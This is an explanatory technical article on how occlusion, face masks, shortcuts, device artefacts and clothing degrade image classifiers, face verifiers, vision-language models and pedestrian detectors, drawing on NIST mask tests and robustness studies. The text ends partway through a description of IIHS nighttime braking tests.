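# How accessories, device artefacts and unusual posture cause image recognition to fail

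## How image recognition works and what counts as a disruptive trait

Image recognition means automatically identifying what a picture shows, such as an object, a disease or a particular person. Current systems do this with neural networks, which are programs containing millions or billions of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the outputs match the correct answers on a large collection of example images. Hospitals use these systems to read chest X-rays, carmakers to find pedestrians, and border agencies to compare travellers with their passport photographs.

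A disruptive trait is a feature that makes an image recognition system more likely to give a wrong answer without changing what the correct answer is. Examples can include a surgical mask, a chest drain, a smeared lens or a person lying on the floor. Disruptive traits are a small part of nuisance variation, which is all the variation in images that is irrelevant to the correct answer, such as lighting, viewpoint or clothing. Networks cope with most nuisance variation, and it is hard to tell by eye which kinds will cause errors. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) altered test images for vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text. Averaged over nine models, strong darkening reduced accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, while a mild blur like that of patterned glass reduced it by 8.1. The definition is therefore based on errors rather than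 on how odd the image looks to a person.

### One photograph, three systems

Suppose a station camera photographs a man with a bicycle, and three systems process the picture. (The scores here are invented.)

A classifier gives one label to the whole image. Its network passes the pixels through many layers of arithmetic and ends with a score for each label on its list. A last step usually rescales the scores so that they sum to one, for example 0.80 for "bicycle", 0.15 for "motorcycle" and 0.05 for all other labels combined. The classifier then picks the label with the highest score, even if the picture shows nothing on the list.

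A detector also reports where things are. It proposes many rectangles, each with a label and a confidence score, and discards those that score below a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, it keeps the boxes around the man (0.91) and the bicycle (0.74) and discards one around a lamp post that looks faintly like a person (0.12). If a rain poncho lowers the man's score to 0.45, the detector discards his box too, and a system that uses its output cannot distinguish this scene from a platform with nobody on it.

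A face verifier at a passport gate checks whether a man is the passport's holder. Its network turns his face into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and does the same with the passport photograph. Photographs of the same person get similar lists, so the verifier accepts the match if the similarity of the two lists is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.40, it would accept a similarity of 0.65. A scarf over the man's chin might lower the similarity to 0.35, and the verifier would then reject the match. A scarf in the passport photograph has the same effect.

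All three decisions depend on comparing numbers, so a trait can change the scores considerably without causing an error. For example, the system still picks "bicycle" at 0.60 over "motorcycle" at 0.30.

### What training assumes

Training looks for the function *f* with the lowest average error over *n* labelled examples, (1/*n*) Σ L(*yᵢ*, *f*(*xᵢ*)), where *xᵢ* is an image, *yᵢ* is its correct label and L measures how wrong a prediction is. A low average is evidence of how *f* will perform on future images only if they come from the same distribution *p*(*x*, *y*) as the examples, meaning that the same combinations of image and label occur with the same frequencies. A distribution shift is a difference between the images a system learned from and those it is used on.

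ObjectNet was an early test of how much this can matter. Researchers at MIT and IBM had crowdworkers photograph 313 household objects at varied angles and against varied backgrounds, producing a set of 50,000 pictures. Axios reported in *An obstacle course to make AI better* (December 2019) that the performance of leading systems at the time dropped by 40–45% on this set. Those systems have long since been replaced, and the figure doesn't separate the effects of background, angle and anything else in the crowdworkers' homes.

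To pull the causes apart, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, describe an image by a set of attributes. One of them is the label and the rest are nuisance attributes. In a mammogram the label might be "cancer" or "benign", and a nuisance attribute might be the hospital that took the image. With a single trait *z*, the model is

*x* = *g*(*y*, *z*, *u*)

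where *u* is everything else that affects the picture and *g* is the process that produces it. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, use a close relative of this model. They distinguish "core" features, which belong to the label, from "style" features such as viewpoint, image quality and body posture. They concede that the border moves with the task: grey may be part of what makes something an elephant, or only the colour that this elephant happens to have.

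Wiles and colleagues assume that *g* does not change, so a bicycle photographed in fog looks the same in training and in use. Only the frequencies of labels and traits can then change, and these factor as *p*(*y*, *z*) = *p*(*z*) · *p*(*y* | *z*). Either the trait becomes more common than in training, or its link with the label changes.

### When the trait becomes more common

A classifier might identify 95% of bare faces correctly and 45% of masked ones. If one training image in a thousand shows a mask, its average accuracy on images with the same mix is 94.95%. If 30% of the faces it is later used on wear masks, accuracy falls to 80%, even though the network is unchanged and masks are no more predictive of the label than before.

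By the same arithmetic, a trait that is rare in the training images can be nearly as harmful as one that is absent. Handling masks so well that they no longer hurt performance would improve this classifier's training average by only 0.05 of a point. If no training image showed a mask, the improvement would be zero. Training therefore puts almost as little pressure on the classifier to learn about masks when they are rare as when they are absent.

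Models also learn little from a few examples. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compared how often a concept occurred in the training data of image-and-text models with how well the models recognised it. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the count, so going from ten examples to a hundred improved it about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. Concepts with no examples did clearly worse than the rest, so even a few examples help somewhat. The study counted the things to be recognised, not the traits that accompany them, so it supports the point about traits only by analogy.

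However, a trait that is absent from the training images does not always cause errors. A network trained on several values of an attribute can learn to ignore that attribute, so that a new value does no harm. Wiles and colleagues saw this with simple computer-drawn shapes. Every method they tried named the colour of unfamiliar shapes perfectly, but unfamiliar colours caused errors when the task was to name the shape. Whether a trait is disruptive therefore depends on the task as well as the training images.

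### When the link changes

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen trained a small network to tell whether people in celebrity photographs wore glasses, after lowering the image quality of the pictures with glasses. The network was wrong on 2% of new pictures prepared in the same way. When the people with glasses had the sharper pictures instead, the error rate rose to 65%, worse than chance, because the network had largely learned to recognise poor image quality.

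Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, use Bayes' theorem to show where such a link enters. The probability of a label given an image splits into three factors. One depends on the core features, one is the overall frequency of the label, and the third is the ratio

*p*(*z* | *y*, core) / *p*(*z* | core),

that is, how common the trait is among training images with this label, relative to all training images with the same core features. If 40% of the latter are blurred but 80% of those labelled "glasses" are, the ratio is 2, and blur alone doubles the probability of "glasses". Yang and colleagues also count rarity as a cause of lower confidence. Strictly read, though, the formula gives a ratio of one to any trait that is equally rare under every label, so an ideal classifier with unlimited data would not suffer from rarity alone. Real networks suffer because they have to estimate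 from the few examples they get. A changed link would mislead the ideal classifier too.

How tempting the link is can be worked out in a model by Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*. Their classifier sees two noisy features, one carrying the label and one the trait, each with a separability *m* that measures how easily the feature's two values can be told apart. Let τ be the weight on the trait relative to the weight on the label's own feature. With both labels equally common, accuracy is

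Φ( (*m*₁ ± τ*m*₂) / √(*m*₁ + τ²*m*₂) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The plus sign holds for images whose trait agrees with the label and the minus sign for those whose trait contradicts it. Set both separabilities to 2, the moderate value that Pan and colleagues use. A classifier that ignores the trait (τ = 0) gets 92.1% right in both groups. If the trait goes with the label in every training image, the best choice on those images is τ = 1, which yields 97.7%. On images that contradict the link, the same classifier gets 50%. It has gained 5.6 points in training at the price of 42 points elsewhere, and nothing in the training data reveals the price.

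Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, compared the damage in experiments with 26 methods and more than 100,000 models. A broken link between trait and label did the most damage, followed by trait values missing from training and then by rare ones. Adding missing or rare values to a broken link made hardly any further difference. But 99% of the images in their linked training sets fit the link, and breaking a looser one might well rank lower. The two changes also occur together in practice, since a new clinic may both have more patients with drains and insert them for a different reason.

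### Five routes to failure

The frequencies determine when a trait becomes dangerous. Within the picture, the trait can lead to an error in five ways.

A disruptive trait can hide evidence by covering part of an object or face, which is called occlusion. A scarf over the lower half of a face, for example, hides the mouth and chin, and no amount of training can recover the missing pixels.

A disruptive trait can change how the person or object itself looks. A thick winter coat, for example, leaves a person in full view but gives them an outline and texture that the system may not associate with people.

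A disruptive trait can add a misleading cue. Axios mentions a kettle in a bathroom. The kettle looks normal, but in the training images, tiles and a basin appeared with other objects. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the patient's age, the scanning position and the font of the text on chest X-rays as shortcuts in medical images.

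It can damage the signal, as a greasy fingerprint on a phone's lens does by smearing the whole picture a little.

A disruptive trait can also change how an object's parts are arranged. Boris Katz of MIT told Axios that a robot should recognise a chair lying upside down on the floor and not mistake it for a backpack. The chair still has its seat, back and legs, but they are not in their usual positions.

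A single trait may disrupt recognition in more than one way. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen describe a case in which systems seemed able to tell a person's gender from the texture of the iris. The software that cut the iris out of the photograph left in some eyelashes, and mascara made these thicker and darker. The lashes covered part of the texture and also indicated the person's gender. Accuracy dropped on images without cosmetics.

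The phrase "device artefact" can mean either a device in the scene or an effect of the device that took the picture. A pacemaker on a chest X-ray is a device in the scene, and it will appear on an X-ray from any machine that images the chest. Lens blur is an effect of the camera, and a better lens would remove it. "Imaging artefact" covers only effects of the camera, the scanner or later processing. The distinction affects the remedy, since a hospital can replace a faulty detector plate but cannot remove a patient's pacemaker for an X-ray. Deliberate disguise and adversarial attack are a different problem, because somebody chooses the alteration to fool the system.

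### Measuring the damage

The simplest measure is the accuracy drop, which is the accuracy on unaltered images minus the accuracy on altered ones, in percentage points. One of the models that Saxena and colleagues tested, Molmo2-8B, answered 88.4% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly with clean images and 54.5% under the most harmful alteration, a drop of 33.9 points. Without any image it still got 40% right, by guessing and from the wording of the questions, so the alteration removed about 70% of the accuracy that the images had added. An average drop can hide a much larger drop on a small group of images, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the system does worst.

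Face verification needs two error rates because a system can wrongly reject a person or wrongly accept one. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of the same person that the system rejects, so 20 rejections in 1,000 such comparisons give an FNMR of 0.02. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons of different people that it accepts, so 10 acceptances in 100,000 give an FMR of 0.0001. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes them as FNMR(T) and FMR(T) in its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) because both depend on the threshold T. Raising T lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR. Lowering T so that people in scarves can pass therefore also makes the system more likely to accept impostors.

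Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports the 2026 result of a mid-table algorithm. On border photographs, with the threshold set for one false match in a million, it had a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 0.0108, or 108 wrong rejections in 10,000. Such figures apply to the photographs tested, and NIST's *FRTE Demographics* warns that false non-matches depend strongly on image quality. It gives the example of a camera that photographs very tall or short people's faces at a tilt because nobody adjusts it for their height.

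The last measure, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a system scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two diseased patients get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones get 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The diseased patient has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If a blurred lens halved all five scores, their order and the AUROC would stay the same, but a clinic that raises the alarm at 0.5 would go from finding one of its two diseased patients to finding neither.

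## Covered objects and covered faces

Occlusion interferes with recognition by hiding part of the object or face and by adding the occluder's edges, colours and textures, which the network processes along with the rest of the picture.

### What an occluder does inside a network

A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge in the early layers or a wheel in the later ones. The result is a grid of positions with a list of feature values *hᵢ* at each position *i*. Many of these networks then average the lists over all *N* positions and take a weighted sum, so the score for "cat" is

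*s* = (1/*N*) Σ *w* · *hᵢ*,

where *w* holds the weights for that label. Suppose an occluder covers a set of positions *O* and produces features *oᵢ* there. The score becomes

*s′* = *s* − (1/*N*) Σ *w* · *hᵢ* + (1/*N*) Σ *w* · *oᵢ*,

with both sums running over *O*. The first sum is the lost evidence, and the second is the occluder's own contribution. A suitcase in front of a cat takes ears and whiskers away from the score for "cat". If "suitcase" is also on the list, the same arithmetic with different weights raises its score. The formula is a little too tidy, because filters at the suitcase's edge respond to a mixture of suitcase and cat.

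Covering the same amount of an object with different things gives an idea of how much recognition is affected by what the covering adds to the image. In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020) pasted white boxes, noise, textures and cut-out objects onto photographs of vehicles. With 40–60% of the vehicle covered, the convolutional network ResNeXt named 94.5% of the vehicles correctly behind white boxes but only 76.7% behind cut-out objects. Most of that 18-point difference probably comes from what the cut-out objects added, although they also differed from the boxes in shape.

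In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) covered more than half of each object and had networks choose among 23 labels. One network, DeiT, got 72.8% right when the objects were behind white boxes but only 35.9% when the boxes had a zebra print. "Zebra" was one of the 23 labels, so the print may have acted as evidence for a wrong answer. Another network, Swin, did slightly better with the zebra print (76.2%) than with white boxes (72.2%).

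### Blank patches and transformers

DeiT and Swin are vision transformers, which cut the picture into small square patches and turn each one into a list of numbers. In every layer, a calculation called attention mixes information between patches, with weights that depend on what the patches contain. Patches that show the covering object can therefore get a low weight, whereas a convolutional filter applies the same weights everywhere in the picture.

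Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, tested recognition of partly hidden pictures by dividing each ImageNet picture into 196 squares, 16 pixels wide, and blackening a random selection. With half of the squares black, a convolutional network called ResNet50 got 0.1% of the pictures right, no better than guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 labels. A small DeiT, a vision transformer with about as many parameters, still got 70% right. A larger DeiT got 37% right with nine tenths of the squares black.

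They also compared the features that each network computed before and after the blackening. With a quarter of the squares black, the correlation was 0.32 for ResNet50 and 0.90 for the larger DeiT. In the transformer's deeper layers, attention concentrated on the visible squares.

The 0.1% figure is a poor guide to how real occluders affect convolutional networks. About 98 scattered black squares add sharp edges all over the picture, so hardly any filter in the later layers gets clean input. A single black box does much less harm. When Kassaw and colleagues hid more than half of an object behind one, ResNet-50 still chose the right label out of 23 in 54.0% of cases, compared with about 4% for guessing.

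ResNet50 was also an old design by then. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) repeated the test with Swin and ConvNeXt, a more modern convolutional network. ConvNeXt was only slightly worse than Swin when less than half of the picture was missing, and clearly worse when more was missing. Swin also had a slight advantage in computer-generated scenes where one object moved in front of another. Much of the gap in the 2021 comparison may therefore come from ResNet50's older design and training rather than from convolution itself.

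A transformer design does not guarantee robustness to covered objects either. Kassaw and colleagues tested several transformers, and the accuracy of one, ViT-B, fell from 80.0% to 36.7% when black boxes hid up to half of the object. The accuracy of VGG-16, a much older convolutional network, fell only from 75.5% to 70.7%. It is unclear why ViT-B's accuracy fell so much.

Blank squares are also easier for transformers when they line up with the network's patches, because the network can then ignore whole patches and keep the others intact. A wire fence or foliage covers part of nearly every patch. Kassaw and colleagues imitated this with grey squares 1 to 16 pixels wide that together covered a quarter, half or three quarters of the object. Swin, whose patches are typically 4 pixels wide, did worse relative to people with squares of 4 pixels or less than with squares of 8 or more. In a companion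 test, the difference between grids or slanting lines and solid boxes was about 9 points at the heaviest coverage. Only five people took part in each test, labelling 50 pictures each, so the size of the gap is a rough estimate.

### Objects that something really hides

Most studies of occlusion paste the occluder into the image, because that is easy and gives exact control over coverage. To get real occluders, Kassaw and colleagues cut 88,000 pictures of 23 kinds of object, including parrots, tigers and zebras, from videos whose labels recorded how much of each object was hidden. They trained 14 versions of various networks on uncovered objects only and tested them on objects from other videos.

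Twenty people also labelled 200 pictures each, drawn from a smaller set of 552. For this set, Kassaw and colleagues had removed small and blurred pictures so that occlusion would be the main difficulty. They left the two weakest participants out of the average. The percentages of correct labels on the smaller set were:

| | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
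| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 75.5 | 67.4 | 55.4 |
| ResNeXt-50 (convolutional) | 79.9 | 69.0 | 62.0 |
| CompositionalNet (part-based) | 67.9 | 54.3 | 44.0 |
| Swin-B with Mixup (transformer) | 94.0 | 83.7 | 77.2 |
| People | 94.7 | 86.2 | 80.0 |

Mixup is a training method that blends pairs of images. People lost 14.7 points between the first column and the last, and the best network lost 16.8. If people are a fair stand-in for an ideal observer, the network's loss came mostly from information missing from the remaining pixels. The 2.8-point gap that remained is about five of the 184 pictures at that level.

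On the full test set of 26,400 pictures, which still included the small and blurred ones, the same network's score fell much further, from 89.4% to 59.7%. The difference suggests that a good part of the larger drop comes from occlusion combined with other traits, since an animal at the back of a herd is likely to be both partly hidden and far away.

The same problem affects the comparison of real and pasted occluders. With up to half of the object hidden, this network scored 76.0% with real occluders, 86.3% with pasted objects and 88.2% with black boxes. Pasting an occluder onto an easy picture leaves the rest of the picture easy, so it probably understates how much occlusion reduces accuracy in use. Still, pasted occluders put the 14 versions in nearly the same order as real ones, so they are reasonable for choosing between networks, though poor for predicting an error rate.

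Kassaw and colleagues also conclude that none of the networks has a special advantage under occlusion, because they all lose accuracy at about the same rate. The losses are similar in percentage points but differ as a proportion of each network's original accuracy. On the full set, with more than half of the object hidden, the best network kept 67% of its original accuracy, while VGG-16 kept 57%.

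### Modelling parts and occluders separately

CompositionalNet, in the third row of the table, is an attempt by Kortylewski and colleagues to build resistance to occlusion into the network. It keeps the filters of an ordinary convolutional network but replaces the weighted sum at the end with a set of typical features, such as the top of a bicycle wheel or the side of a school bus, and the places where they usually occur on each kind of object from several viewpoints. It also has a few simple models of occluders. At each position, it compares how well the features fit the object and an occluder, then bases the label mainly on the positions that fit the object. This amounts to removing the second sum in the formula above.

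Kortylewski and colleagues trained a CompositionalNet on uncovered vehicles and tested it on 73 photographs in which a real object hid 60–80% of the vehicle. It identified 91.8% correctly, while an ordinary ResNeXt with the same filters identified 73.9%. Pasting occluders into the training images raised the ResNeXt's accuracy to 89.0%, two photographs short of the CompositionalNet's result.

CompositionalNet's advantage shrank with more kinds of object. On 100 ImageNet labels, with pasted objects hiding 60–80% of the target object, it got 16.0% right, against 10.5% for a ResNeXt trained on pictures with erased patches. But it was about three percentage points worse than the ResNeXt on uncovered objects. On the full video test set of Kassaw and colleagues, CompositionalNet came last of all 14 versions at every level of real occlusion. It scored 32.1% with more than half of the object hidden,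 against 43.0% for VGG-16, but it was already nearly nine points behind on uncovered objects.

Kassaw and colleagues suspect that the greater variety of objects and scenes is the cause. The kind of object may matter as well as the number. A bus is rigid, so its wheels and windows match a stored layout, but a cat's legs can be in many positions. Kortylewski and colleagues wrote that their method should learn to model animals better.

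### Models that describe a scene or act in it

Recognising a half-hidden lorry is a different ability from detecting that half of it is hidden. The second ability matters when someone asks a vision-language model how many tyres the lorry has.

In *Beyond the Visible*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built a test on partly covered objects from photographs in which one object was in full view. They used an image generator to make a second object and pasted it in front of the first or beside it, so they always knew what the covered part looked like. They made 4,588 multiple-choice questions from 1,365 such pictures. Some asked only whether an object was partly covered, while others asked what its hidden part looked like or what percentage of it was hidden.

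Twenty-two models, among them GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered the questions. Many did about as well as chance at telling whether an object was partly covered. Most errors were missed coverings, because the models tended to report a covered part only when the evidence was overwhelming. Their descriptions of the hidden part got worse as more of the object was covered. Larger models and models that reason before answering did somewhat better, but the improvement levelled off. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best but was still well behind the average of three volunteers. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the gap may have narrowed. A model that treats the visible part as the whole object gives its user no hint that another photograph would help.

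For a robot, the consequence is a failed movement. A vision-language-action model takes a camera picture and a written instruction, such as "open the top drawer and put the bowl inside", and outputs movements for a robot arm. In *LIBERO-Occ*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted a standard set of simulated tasks by placing an extra object between the camera and whatever the arm had to find. They replayed a recorded successful run in each new scene and kept only the scenes where it still worked. This left 2,000 scenes in which a blocked path for the arm could not explain a failure.

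Five existing models completed 88–96% of the original tasks and 41–57% of the occluded ones. Their success depended strongly on what was out of view:

- With the destination hidden, they completed 67–82% of the tasks.
- With the object to be grasped hidden, they completed 29–48%.
- With both hidden, they completed 10–28%.

Li and colleagues point out that grasping requires an exact position, while a bowl can land a little off-centre in a drawer without harm.

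The extra object also changes the scene, so some of the loss could come from unfamiliar clutter rather than hidden evidence. Adding a second camera on the robot's wrist helps separate these causes. It improved success by 2.2–8.3 points in the original scenes and by 22.1–45.5 points in the occluded ones. Because the clutter was still in the main picture, much of the loss must have come from evidence the main camera could not capture.

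Success on the original tasks did not predict success under occlusion. OpenVLA-OFT, which had the highest success rate on the original tasks, fell from 95.8% to 48.0%. UniVLA, which had the lowest at 88.3%, did best under occlusion with 57.1%. In the object recognition tests, by contrast, the order of the networks hardly changed.

Li and colleagues also trained a model to generate the missing wrist view from the main picture before choosing a movement. It completed 65.1% of the occluded tasks, and 74.0% when it received the real wrist view. A generated view contains no new measurement, only what is likely given the training scenes, and Li and colleagues warn that it may be inaccurate when very little of the object is visible. All of these results come from a simulator, so they are weak evidence of success rates on a real robot.

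### How a mask disrupts each stage of face verification

A face verifier usually detects the face and aligns it to a standard position before computing and comparing embeddings. A mask can cause problems at each of these four stages.

A face recognition system must first detect the face, but a mask hides the mouth and usually the nose. In NIST's 2020 tests, many algorithms rarely failed to produce an embedding from a masked photograph, but some failed on nearly all of them. NIST counted each failure as a very low similarity, so a failure on a genuine traveller's photograph counted as a wrong rejection.

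**Alignment.** The system locates landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose, then rotates and scales the picture to put them in standard positions. When cloth covers half of the landmarks, the system has to estimate the face's position from the rest. If the estimate is wrong, the network receives a shifted or tilted face, and all the features it computes change. It may also process a region that is not a face. The count of failed embeddings does not include these errors, because the system still produces an embedding from the wrong pixels.

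Covering part of a face affects recognition more when the network relies heavily on that part. *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* (Borsukiewicz, Klein and Samhi, 2025) used photographs of 1,000 celebrities to examine which pixels contributed most to the similarity that nine face networks calculated between two pictures of the same person. The nose accounted for 18.9–29.7% of the most important area, depending on the network, and the rest was spread over many parts of the face. Covering just the most important 1% of the pixels lowered the similarity by 0.115 on average, compared with 0.029 for randomly placed covers. An ordinary mask covers far more than 1% of the pixels, including the nose.

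When a system compares two photographs of a face, a mask in one of them lowers their similarity score, as the scarf did in the passport example. More pairs that show the same person therefore fall below the threshold that the operator chose for bare faces.

### NIST's mask tests of 2020

NIST measured the combined effect during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, July 2020) reported results for 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic. *FRVT Part 6B* (NIST IR 8331, November 2020), by the same researchers, added 65 newer algorithms and covered 152 in all.

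Both tests used about 6.2 million photographs from US immigration and border control. The reference photographs were good frontal portraits from applications for immigration benefits. The comparison photographs came from webcams at the border, where people were in a hurry and the background was sometimes bright. The eyes in these photographs were on average only 38 pixels apart. Software found the landmarks on each face and drew a plain mask over it. Ngan and colleagues then ran 3.2 million comparisons between photographs of the same person and 200 million between photographs of different people.

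At a threshold set for a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 100,000, the best algorithms had a false non-match rate (FNMR) of about 0.3% without masks. With the largest mask, which reached nearly to the eyes and hid around 70% of the face, the best FNMR was about 5%.

Suppose 100,000 travellers pass through gates that use one of the best algorithms. The gates wrongly reject about 300 of them if their faces are bare, and about 5,000 if everyone wears the largest mask. Staff would then have to check 4,700 more people by hand, although the algorithm still recognises 95% of travellers from less than a third of the face.

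Other algorithms performed much worse. Some newer ones with an FNMR below 1% on bare faces rejected 10–40% of masked faces. *Evaluation of Face Recognition Accuracy for Subjects Potentially Wearing Face Masks* (2020), a conference presentation the NIST team gave that October, compared two older algorithms. With a medium-sized mask, the FNMR of one rose from 0.4% to 2.4% and that of the other from 1% to 43%. A buyer who knew only the bare-face rates would have expected a small difference.

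The higher the mask sat on the face, the more the FNMR rose. For the median pre-pandemic algorithm, a mask that left the nose uncovered multiplied the FNMR by about 10, one at a typical height by 25 and one reaching close to the eyes by 36. For the median newer algorithm, the factors were about 6, 20 and 30. Ngan and colleagues included the lowest position because travellers at a gate could be asked to pull the mask below the nose briefly.

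Among the newer algorithms, wide masks produced about one and a half times as many wrong rejections as rounder ones, as expected, since wide masks usually cover more skin. Many algorithms also did worse with black and red masks than with white and light-blue ones. The masks hid the same parts of the face, so the colour must affect how the software finds the face or what features it computes, but Ngan and colleagues did not know which.

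These figures describe the software of 2020 and shouldn't be applied to current products. Developers were already adapting quickly. Some cut their error rates on masked faces by up to tenfold between their last algorithm before the pandemic and their first after it began, though the median improved by only about a quarter. Ngan and colleagues compared the best results for masked faces in November 2020 with the best results for bare faces in mid-2017.

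The tests also left out much of what happens at a real gate. The drawn masks fit every face, have no pattern and do not affect the camera's exposure. A real black mask reflects little light, so a camera with automatic exposure may brighten the picture and wash out the skin around the eyes. A white mask may do the reverse. Kassaw and colleagues found smaller losses with pasted occluders than with real ones. The same may be true of masks, but results from pictures of parrots and tigers cannot establish that. The tests covered only one-to-one comparisons of cooperative people and did not break the masked results down by demographic group. Ngan and colleagues advise operators to test their own algorithm on their own images of people wearing real masks.

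### When both photographs show a mask

In the comparisons so far, only the new photograph showed a mask, and the FMR usually fell too, though by less than half. This fits the explanation above that a mask in one of two pictures makes them less alike, whether or not they show the same person.

An airport might instead photograph travellers in their masks at both check-in and the gate, and compare the two photographs. Ngan and colleagues simulated this by drawing masks on both photographs. Many algorithms wrongly rejected fewer people than when only one photograph was masked, but for most of them the false match rate (FMR) was 10 to 100 times as high at the same threshold. A gate set to accept one impostor in 100,000 would therefore accept 10 to 100 of every 100,000.

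A likely reason is that two strangers in light-blue masks share a large area of the same colour and outline, which makes their embeddings more similar if the embeddings include that area. The masks also hide the lower half of both faces, which could have helped tell them apart.

Two algorithms, from the companies Idemia and Pensees, avoided the problem. Their FMR stayed about the same whether neither, one or both faces were masked. Ngan and colleagues outline one way to achieve this. The software first checks each photograph for a mask. It computes an embedding of the area around the eyes for every face, and a second embedding of the whole face if the face is bare. It compares whole faces when both are bare and eye areas in all other cases. This keeps the mask's own features out of the comparison.

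### Why a second attempt may not help

A traveller wrongly rejected at a passport gate can try again. This works well when the traveller can change the cause, such as a turned head, a grimace or a shadow. Ngan and colleagues caution that retrying may not work for masks if the algorithm fails on them systematically.

If each attempt failed independently with a probability of 5%, only 0.25% of travellers would fail twice, and the 5,000 rejections in the example would shrink to 250. If the algorithm always fails on the same faces, because their eye areas are not distinctive enough for it or because it misplaces their landmarks, all 5,000 will fail again. Real gates presumably lie between these extremes, but where they lie cannot be determined from NIST's overall error rates, because that would require repeated attempts by the same masked people. Moving the mask before the second attempt is better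 than simply trying again, because it gives the algorithm new evidence.

### Glasses, head coverings, facial markings and facial differences

The mask tests offer only indirect evidence about other things that cover or alter a face. Some people in NIST's photographs wore glasses, but Ngan and colleagues neither recorded this nor drew glasses on anyone, so their results contain no error rate for spectacles or safety goggles. Wearing goggles with a mask is worth testing separately, because a mask leaves mainly the area around the eyes for recognition, and goggles cover that area. Adding the separate effects of mask and goggles could badly underestimate their joint effect.

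A hat or a headscarf that leaves the face free covers the hair, ears and perhaps the forehead. Such coverings should reduce accuracy less than a mask does, because the nine networks that Borsukiewicz and colleagues examined relied most on the centre of the face. This is a prediction, not a measured error rate. A scarf or veil over the nose and mouth hides about the same area as a mask, so the mask results are a better guide to its effect, although folds and patterns may cause alignment errors that NIST's plain masks did not.

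Tattoos and face paint may hide little skin while adding strong lines and colours. The 1% experiment shows that a small change in the wrong place can matter. A reduction of 0.115 would lower a similarity of 0.50 to 0.385, which would be rejected at a threshold of 0.40. The average reduction was slightly larger for women (0.125) than for men (0.104). But Borsukiewicz and colleagues deliberately chose the most damaging pixels, whereas a tattoo can be anywhere on the face. Their reduction for random positions, 0.029, may be closer to the typical case. Neither 0.115 nor 0.029 is an error rate for people with tattoos.

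Facial differences from birth, injury or surgery leave the face uncovered. The risk is more in detection and alignment, which depend on finding landmarks in roughly their usual places. A difference that appears in both photographs could even make a person easier to recognise, if the system gets as far as comparing them. After an operation or injury, though, the old passport photograph may no longer match the face. Neither study reports results for this group. If one traveller in 1,000 had a facial difference and the gate rejected all of these travellers, the overall FNMR would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points.

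## Clothing and carried objects in pedestrian and weapon detection

A detector has to recognise people whatever they wear or carry. Clothing can hide or break up a person's outline, and a carried object can add a shape typical of a different label. Missing a pedestrian is more dangerous than a false alarm when a car relies on the detector to brake. False alarms are better documented than misses for school cameras used to detect guns.

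### From video to braking or an alert

The detector in the railway station example worked on a single picture. A car or a security system runs a detector on every frame of a video and adds further steps before it acts:

1. The detector keeps the boxes that score above its threshold, as in the station example. If two boxes with the same label overlap heavily, many detectors also delete the one with the lower score as a duplicate.
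2. A tracker links boxes in successive frames that seem to show the same object. The object's past positions give its speed and direction.
3. The software decides what to do. A car predicts where the object is going and brakes if the two paths cross. A gun detector sends the picture to a person, who may call the police.

Weak detection can make a car brake late as well as fail to brake. Suppose a tracker accepts a pedestrian only after the detector finds them in three frames in a row (the numbers here are invented). If the detector finds someone in ordinary clothes in 95% of frames, it will find them in all of any three frames 86% of the time. If an unusual coat lowers the rate to 50%, this falls to 12.5%. The tracker will probably still accept the person after a while, but the car will be closer to them by then. At 40 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 9 metres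 to stop. If it starts to brake 5 metres before the pedestrian, it hits them at about 26 km/h.

The three-frame rule also removes false alarms, but fewer than it would if errors in consecutive frames were independent. With independent errors, a false box that appears in 1% of frames would appear in three in a row only once in a million times. In practice, an object in someone's hand looks almost the same a fraction of a second later, so the network is likely to repeat its mistake.

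### Reflective clothing and automatic braking

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, tested the effect of clothing on three 2023 cars: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, describe the method. Each car approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h (25 mph) in the dark while an adult mannequin crossed from the near or the far side. The mannequin wore one of four outfits:

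- black clothing
- black clothing with a reflective running jacket
- black clothing with reflective strips, 3 cm wide, on the limbs and major joints
- white clothing

The crosswalk either had no street lighting or was lit to 10 lux or to the 20 lux that US federal guidance recommends. All these runs used low beams. A few more used high beams, with the mannequin in black and no street lighting.

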